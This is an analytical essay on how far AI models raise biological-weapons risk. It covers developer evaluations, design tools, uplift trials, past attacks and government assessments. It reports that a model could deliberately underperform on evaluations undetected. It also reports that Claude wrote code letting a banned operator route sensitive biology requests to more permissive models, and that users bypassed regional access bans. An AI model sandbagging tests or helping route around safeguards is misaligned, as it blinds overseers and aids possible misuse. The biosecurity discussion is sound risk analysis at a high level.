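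A year later, OpenAI's wording had hardly changed. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company says it is "treating" all three models in that family as High in biological and chemical risk. That wording leaves unclear whether the company now thinks the models meet its definition of High. OpenAI writes differently when it has made a finding. In the Astra card, it says it believes the model "meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold", which is the level above High, but it makes no such claim about biology.

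OpenAI uses four tests for Critical capability in biology, all of which require a model to predict the results of experiments. Three of the tests are new with Astra. Much of the data is unpublished, so a model can't have memorised those answers. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four. On the three tests where a higher score is better, it got 0.53, 0.40 and 0.42, against thresholds of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.53, 0.30 and 0.43, so Astra did much better on only one. The results are fairly reassuring about the design of new threats, but the thresholds are provisional. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and for the new tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

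Two tests that OpenAI has now dropped show that such results can be unreliable. One asked models to find the single working protein among five candidates without telling them that there was only one. Some versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the test software. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6% on this test and the newer Astra scored zero, but this is weak evidence that Astra knows less about proteins.

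A model might also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes do this undetected when testers instructed it to. There is no sign that it did so on the biology tests, but the finding makes a low score slightly less reassuring.

Reflection AI uses a different standard. It rated its model Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats beyond those from comparable open-weight models. This standard is a sensible way to decide whether one more release makes a difference, but it is seriously flawed as a measure of risk over time. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report a limited effect, even though the tenth model may be far more capable than the first.

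### What design tools have produced

The National Academies committee found in its March 2025 report that existing biological design tools could design toxins and other relatively simple molecules, but not a new virus from scratch. It also found that the data needed to train a model to design one did not exist.

Later that year, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA instead of text, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages. When they built and tested the designs, 16 produced working viruses. People had previously used AI to design single proteins or small groups of genes, so this was a real advance.

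The researchers started from a small and very well-studied bacteriophage, so their result was a smaller step than the phrase "AI-designed virus" suggests. Evo 2's viable designs also stay close to known sequences, according to later work that Chan and colleagues review. Chan and colleagues put the capabilities in a rough order, from predicting a protein's structure, through designing a protein, a gene and a genome, to constructing a living organism and then one with hazardous properties. A dangerous human pathogen would probably need several further traits, such as the ability to spread between people and evade immunity. Chan and colleagues found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in the laboratory that it worked.

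News of the result kept spreading long after the experiment. Pannu cited it to Congress in December 2025. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* dates the announcement to August 2026, and in October 2026 the presenter of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast, placed it "earlier this year" and called it "yet another powerful warning sign". A listener could easily have taken this for a second advance, but the ability dated from 2025, and much of the growth in 2026 was in the number of people who had heard of it.

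RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled an index of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries to see how common worrying tools are. Developers released almost as many of the tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The analysts then examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. They rated 13 of them (23%) as having high potential for misuse, and 8 of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. The finding that eight tools of concern are freely available is useful to a regulator and fits Pannu's view that few tools need controls, but the numbers are too small to support general claims about what share of dangerous tools are open. The analysts also found no correlation between how open a tool was and how much it could contribute to misuse, which suggests that developers weren't systematically holding back the riskier ones.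 A separate survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

The growth in the number of tools is a real change. But the ratings describe a single point in time, so they can't show whether the dangerous share is rising.

Design tools can also weaken existing defences. DNA suppliers' screening software has relied heavily on similarity to known hazardous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reported that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that the software did not reliably detect them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix. The programs then caught about 97% of the redesigned versions judged most likely to keep their original function. The work was done on computers, so it did not establish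 how many of the designs would function.

In this case, the risk and awareness of it changed at different times. The gap in screening opened when design tools became good enough to exploit it. The study made people aware of the gap, and the fix that followed reduced the risk for orders placed with suppliers that installed it. Headlines in October 2025 made the danger seem new, although the fix had recently reduced it.

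### From a score to a risk

A newer model's higher score is good evidence of a real change in ability if testers asked both models the same questions in the same way. The 14-point rise on the VCT roughly meets that condition, although part of it may come from differences in set-up, such as how testers treated refusals.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. In one SecureBio benchmark, a model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's own report says it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. The Astra card reports 83% for a version of Astra without safety training and 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. Astra's lead is 14 points using the card's figures, but one point using the figure from GPT-5.6 Sol's report. The 14-point lead is the sounder comparison because both models did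 the same tasks.

Giving a new test to an old model changes only awareness of the risk. Reflection AI ran the July 2026 edition of the pathogen test on 13 models, and all of them scored at least 48%, above the expert reference of 31%. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download in August 2025. When these results appeared, freely available models had already been able to outperform experts on such questions for over a year.

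When the test and the model are both new, nobody can tell whether the risk has changed or only awareness of it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several such tests that OpenAI published that November. In one, a model has to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without help. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be concerning, and the test will become useful when testers run it on other models, including older ones. In another, two experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to look for ideas for new threats, and reported that it "shows weakness" at this. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the low scores on the Critical tests.

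Even a solid increase in ability does not by itself show an increase in risk. Turner's preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is largely about this gap. In a benchmark, the model answers clear questions written by an expert, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, judge the answer and then carry it out by hand. If a model gets 58% of hard questions right, the novice may have no way of knowing which answers are among the 42% it gets wrong. Models seem to give wrong answers in practice too. In a 2025 laboratory trial, language models frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

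Safeguards widen the gap further. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't show what the public can get from it. In SecureBio's later test of the released model's safeguards, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best performers on that test refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests. The filters therefore reduce the risk but don't remove it, and they offer no protection against open-weight models.

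Benchmarks may also understate the danger. Most of them test one model answering one question at a time. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can do more when software lets it plan, use other tools and act on the results. Astra was the first model in SecureBio's tests to generate usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power, which gives chatbot users some of the power of specialised design tools. SecureBio's scientists also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks that could serve either good or harmful ends, though the experts still had to make up for its limited judgement. If AI mainly makes skilled people faster, tests that compare models with experts to judge the help they could give novices will miss part of the effect.

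Experts disagree about how much weight to give each side. They can all accept every score in the table above and still disagree, as Alstott and Walsh do, about which step of an attack is hardest, because a question benchmark can't determine that.

Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, for their February 2026 report. They concluded that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge, but that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much AI increases the overall level of biological and chemical risk. They thought new benchmarks and controlled studies suggested that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but wanted larger studies to confirm it. They could not say whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate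 the risk, partly because a realistic study of weapons development could break national security law or an international treaty, and partly because developers sometimes withhold sensitive results.

Their report came out before GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and scores on several tests have risen since. The higher scores strengthen the judgement about ability but do little to reduce the uncertainty about risk, because in February there was no way to get from a score to a probability of harm.

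## What experiments with people show

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet plus one or more language models. Both attempt the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced each one.

Without random assignment, the most able or motivated people might choose the AI group, and their success would look like uplift. The internet-only group is the baseline. In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists sensitive biological information. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

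Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any data. If they measured 20 outcomes and AI affected none of them, about one would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance, and they could then present it as their finding.

Trials often report uplift as a ratio. If 10% of the internet-only group and 15% of the AI group succeed, the ratio is 1.5. Statisticians call this a "risk ratio", but "risk" here means the participants' chance of success at the task, not the risk of an attack.

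Participants in a planning trial write a document that experts grade, while those in a wet-lab trial have to produce a physical result that staff can measure. The two kinds of trial have produced rather different findings.

### Plans on paper

The first well-known planning trial was RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published in January 2024. It appears to be the experiment that was unfinished when Alstott testified to the Senate. RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how viable each plan was. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large would occur by chance about 64% of the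 time. Compared with the internet-only teams, those with a language model scored slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other. Both were public models from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from the same month, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails, which reduced refusals. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they were larger for the experts, which fits poorly with the view that novices have the most to gain.

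*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., December 2024) reviewed the evidence and found no immediate risk from the models of that time. This was a fair reading of the evidence, but the finding can't be more certain than the trials behind it, which were small or inconclusive. It also doesn't cover later models.

Most trials since then have found that AI helps. In March 2025 Anthropic described a small trial in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with its model did somewhat better, though the difference was not significant, and even the highest-scoring plan contained "critical mistakes that would lead to failure in the real world". Later that year Anthropic reported that experts with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a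 trial with 33 biologists, in which average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. That difference was significant, but the graders judged no plan fully viable.

The largest reported effect on novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who had people answer benchmark questions on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

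The published ratio of 4.16 started from a very low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the novices' accuracy as 5% without AI and 17% with it. These figures give a ratio of only 3.4, so the published ratio presumably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division. The novices also got much less out of the models than the models could provide. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about half the 55% to 61% that recent models scored alone.

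Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the most elaborate planning trial, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant education but no completed degree in the field, except that the nuclear part had no minimum. They divided them into three groups:

- Group A planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.
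- Group B planned without the model and then stopped.
- Group C planned with the model from the start.

Comparing group C with the first-day work of groups A and B shows how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. Comparing group A's two versions is meant to show how much the model helps someone improve an existing plan. The second comparison is weaker because no group revised a plan without the model, and most people would improve a plan if they had another day.

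Graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. This July 2026 result seems inconsistent with the other recent trials, probably because the trials tested different tasks. Answering a hard question about virology is a much narrower task than planning a whole attack, from acquiring materials to release.

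Better models probably explain part of the difference between the null results of early 2024 and the positive results of 2025 and 2026, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so their results don't establish that the risk has grown. The RAND teams used models that refused some requests, Anthropic's later participants had doctorates, and the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues answered set questions. A comparison over time would need a repeat of RAND's trial with the same task, the same kind of teams and new models, and nobody has published one.

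### Novices in the laboratory

Wet-lab trials are much rarer. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked 10 novices to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein, some with AI and some without. The AI users did a little better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 10 people, a result was likely to reach significance only if the difference was very large. In a hypothetical trial with five people in each group, for example, the difference would not be significant by the usual test even if four people succeeded with AI and only one without it.

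Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours.

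The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the classifiers can't explain the result. The organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the other group. Four of its 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome as completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

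| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main outcome, one fewer person succeeded in the group with AI than in the group without it. Press coverage and policy debate have mostly repeated this result, usually as "no significant uplift". That phrase is accurate, but it is easy to mistake for "no uplift", and nine successes among 153 people are too few to establish that.

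### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The interval in the top row runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. With 5 completions in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold on the researchers' test. Twelve would have fallen just short, although most people would consider 12 against 5 a large difference.

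Hong and colleagues make the same point with statistical power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI had doubled the odds of completion (the number of successes per failure), raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

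The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. In a companion survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The researchers and the forecasters all overestimated how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them.

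Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that few people finish because they must succeed at all three tasks, so "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The summary also says the data make a large effect unlikely, which seems right for a fivefold increase but not for a doubling.

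The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. (The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a registered outcome. It is still the best available estimate of novice uplift in a laboratory, and it suggests a modest benefit, or possibly none.

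A modest benefit on each task could compound over a whole sequence. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The result for the full sequence showed no sign of this, but so few people finished that the trial had little ability to detect it.

The main evidence for some uplift comes from the intermediate steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes an early step is also more likely to reach the later ones. In the cell task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its advantage there fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025). However, people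 decide whether to keep attending after they learn which group they are in, so the second comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

The trial's most neglected finding may be that 42 of the 76 novices in the internet-only group succeeded at the cell task without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The baseline for this one skill was therefore higher than specialists had thought. This is a change in awareness, since nobody had checked a year earlier, when novices using online videos would presumably have done about as well.

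Participants' beliefs about whether AI was useful also diverged. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

### What the transcripts show

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenges the obvious explanation for the low completion rate, which is that the models gave adequate instructions but novices lacked the tacit knowledge to carry them out by hand. The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models alongside their laboratory notebooks. They concentrate on the DNA assembly task, the first part of which needs no manual skill. Participants only have to work out on a computer which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and which method will join them.

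The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as requesting the right ones. Since only 12 of them completed the task, the difficulty seemed to be in the lab work. But many had ordered a mix of correct and incorrect pieces and then used the incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count based on what each person used in the final attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people in the AI group | Number |
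|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made both choices correctly, then failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had made mistakes in the computer-based part. Of the 29 who made both choices correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task.

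That figure of 25 is probably too high. People who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there anyway. Some wrong choices may also not have come from a model. But the transcripts contain frequent wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often generated incorrect sequences and recommended incorrect materials. AI users submitted their first requests sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Of the 22 steps, finishing this task was also the only one at which the AI group fell behind. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

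Policy depends a good deal on which explanation is right. If manual skill is the main obstacle, better chatbots will change little, and governments should worry more about trained insiders and about AI agents that place orders with commercial laboratories. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes the SecureBio and RAND researchers, who reach roughly that conclusion. If wrong advice is the main obstacle, each more accurate model reduces that obstacle. The recount suggests that both obstacles were substantial in 2025, since 31 people failed at the choices and 17 at the bench.

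### Why plans improve more than laboratory results

Scoring explains part of the gap between the results of planning trials and laboratory trials. Suppose a procedure has ten essential steps, and a novice with the internet gets six right on paper while a novice with AI gets eight. If each step earns a mark, AI has raised the score by a third. Both novices would still fail in the laboratory, because each plan contains an error that ruins the result. In Anthropic's trials, AI users likewise scored higher, but even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail.

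Novices also struggle to get good answers from AI and to recognise bad ones. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of an experiment is often easier to supply than a good description. In a small trial, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models' false statements misled them, so training offers only limited protection against bad answers.

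People who used the models more were no more successful at the cell task. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and success. This evidence is weak because people who were struggling may have asked the models more questions.

Some of the difficulty comes from laboratory work itself. Written instructions convey technique poorly, which may be why participants preferred videos. Routine work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 such tasks because existing benchmarks, built around images chosen for publication, may miss that ambiguity.

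Sample size explains the rest of the difference between the planning trials and the wet-lab trial. A planning trial gives every participant a score, so a modest number of people is enough for a usable average. The wet-lab trial's main outcome was pass or fail, and 144 of 153 participants failed, which left only nine successes to compare. The two kinds of trial may therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, because a 1.4-fold uplift per laboratory task would be compatible with both.

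None of these trials measured a whole attack. Active Site simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to join them into one continuous project. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, so success would not have shown that a participant could set up alone. The trials could also understate what a determined attacker could do, because participants had a fixed number of hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker could take years and recruit a colleague.

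### From 2025 models to 2026 models

For most of the trial, the available models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models, and benchmark scores have since risen further.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that the newer models handle badly written questions much better. Both improvements would especially help novices, who write poor questions and can't check the answers. The researchers conclude that future trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

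That expectation is reasonable, but it compares only the advice, not the people who receive it. Better advice on the DNA task would have helped some of the 31 people who chose wrongly, but it might not have helped the 17 who chose correctly and still failed, or the 17 who never requested materials. People are also getting more used to chatbots, and developers are connecting models to specialist biology software, which could raise uplift even if the underlying models did not improve. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

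The 2025 result therefore doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 are dangerous. Anyone who dismisses it as out of date still needs evidence that newer models have a larger effect. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described wet-lab trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

A repeat of the trial would need newer models and more participants. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times the size of Active Site's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% at the same 5% threshold. To find out whether uplift had grown since 2025, they would ideally add a third group using the old models, because the baseline may have changed too. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says the first trial took four people's full attention for over a year. The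 team member says the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, not money, but thinks the next one could be quicker because someone has now worked out how to do it.

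## What past attacks, misuse reports and threat assessments show

None of the volunteers in these trials wanted to hurt anyone, and Active Site gave its novices a laboratory to work in. Past attackers had the motive but had to find their own skills, materials and workplace, usually while hiding from the police. Very few succeeded. In the three best-known cases since 1980, biological agents killed five people in total, all in 2001.

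### Three cases

*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with bacteria that cause food poisoning. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The group wanted to keep local voters at home so that its candidates could win a county election, but the plan failed. The attack took only ordinary medical laboratory skills, which some members already had.

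Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Hardly anyone knew that a large biological attack had taken place until a year later, when Rajneesh accused some of his followers and investigators found matching bacteria at the commune.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill on a far larger scale and had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) cites a reconstruction led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, that counts at least six attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. All failed, and the cult had trouble at several stages, from production to release. It also kept interrupting its work because it feared the police were about to close in. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

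Islamic State later had a similar experience with a bigger budget. Sørensen writes that its chemical and biological weapons efforts involved hundreds of people and more than ten million dollars a year. The group carried out dozens of chemical attacks but, as far as the public record shows, never had a usable biological weapon.

Letters containing anthrax spores, posted to American journalists and politicians in the autumn of 2001, killed five people and made another 17 ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Attribution is still difficult. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in a report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*,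 finds the United States not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest of the three attackers worked alone, but had decades of training and a government laboratory. His letters warned the recipients, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible, whereas Aum tried to and failed. The main fear about AI is that it could give a group with Aum's aims the skill of someone like Ivins.

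### What held past programmes back

The best-known explanation for these failures comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she compares state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with Aum's. She argues that these programmes rarely lacked information. Some had the documents, equipment and materials they needed and still failed or took many years, because the necessary skills belonged to particular people and teams. One Soviet plant received written instructions for a weapon that another site had already made, but it needed several years and help from experienced specialists to reproduce it.

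In her account, organisation determines whether people can pool their skills. Scientists learn by watching each other work and comparing failures, so a programme needs stable teams and managers who let them talk. Secrecy makes this harder, because a secret programme tends to divide up the work and limit what each person knows, and it may have to stop or move at short notice, as Aum's did.

Her argument implies that a chatbot can add fairly little, since it mainly supplies information. But some novices with only internet access grew cells in Active Site's trial, which suggests that some tacit knowledge is fairly easy to pick up. The organisational half of her argument is harder to rebut, since a chatbot can't keep a frightened group working together. An AI system that replaced most of the group could avoid this problem, but Sørensen, who worries about this possibility, accepts that current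 models can't replace the group.

Sørensen also points out that the obstacle depends on what the attacker already has. Aum lacked skill and organisation, so better information would have helped it little. A well-equipped state laboratory has both, and may instead be held up by the huge number of possible designs it would have to search through, a search that AI can speed up. I find this persuasive, and it means the history of terrorist failures is weak evidence about the risk from states.

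Even for terrorists, the record can't show what stopped them, because there are few cases and most of the programmes were secret. Aum had poor materials, weak technique, bad management and a fear of the police, and nobody can rerun its programme with a good tutor to see what would have changed. Suppose a group faces four obstacles and each one cuts its chance of success to a tenth, so that an attempt succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If AI removed one obstacle, the chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. But six attempts would still almost certainly all fail, with a probability of 99.4% instead of 99.9%.

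In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

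The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can teach himself dangerous practical work. But the Norwegian worked in chemistry, where Aum also did much better than in biology, so his case is weak evidence about living agents. He had done it by 2011, without a language model. If tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier, the baseline risk was always higher than people thought, and learning this changes only our awareness of it. The title's claim that current models *increase* the risk needs separate evidence of what the models add.

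### What Anthropic found among its own users

AI companies can see some of what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence. In all five cases, the users had bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from certain regions.

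The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A military research institute was to host the work. The request came through a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and set up the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit the results of the virus research.

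In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, in data analysis and study planning.

The other three users met much less resistance. One had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The research concerned how a family of viruses evades the immune system, but its stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the filter let it through. Another user built a catalogue of venom toxins and a tool for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding new painkillers and other medicines. The last redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress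 reports vague. Anthropic built the filter to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, so it wasn't designed to stop trained scientists working on new compounds.

Anthropic describes these people as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The Congressional Research Service included this qualification when it summarised the findings for Congress. But the headline of The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) suggests both a hostile purpose and a successful defence, although Anthropic had left the purpose open and three of the five projects had gone ahead largely unblocked. In the same article, Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, calls for denying such models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. Anthropic had withheld the names of the countries in its biological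 cases, which protects the scientists but prevents outsiders from checking its account.

The cases mostly show risky research that state-supported laboratories were doing and would probably have done without Claude. Anthropic takes them as evidence that scientists linked to hostile states routinely evade its controls, not as evidence that biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude" are imminent. The disclosure is valuable because governments may not have known about this evasion, but it mainly changes awareness of the risk.

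AI may still have added a little to the risk. A scientist who can write a grant application in an hour with AI can submit more of them, and more experiments on dangerous viruses would mean more chances of a laboratory accident. But the applications still have to win funding, and someone has to do the experiments by hand.

In Anthropic's cyber cases, attackers used Claude in operations that stole data from thousands of organisations. In a conventional weapons case, a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In biology, Anthropic described research plans, designs and documents, but no completed crimes or physical tests. This difference is only mildly reassuring, because biological work leaves fewer traces in a chat log than hacking does.

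### How governments describe the threat

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Biological weapons were the possible misuse that worried him most, but he described this misuse as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He feared that AI could pass dangerous knowledge to unsophisticated attackers and that it could generate new pathogens.

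According to LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026), McCallum also said "These risks are real". That is consistent with "not yet realised" if he meant that the danger is credible but hasn't yet led to harm. He didn't make clear whether "not yet realised" means that MI5 has seen no attack, or that it has seen no increase in what attackers can do, which would be much more informative.

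Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness (CBB), part of the country's public health institute, claims more about the present in its June 2026 assessment of man-made biological threats, the first update since 2020. As Sørensen reads it, CBB finds that AI gives limited help to people without a professional background but significant help to competent people, especially in developing new weapons. CBB expects AI to be of little use to untrained people for some time, partly because they can't tell when a chatbot is wrong.

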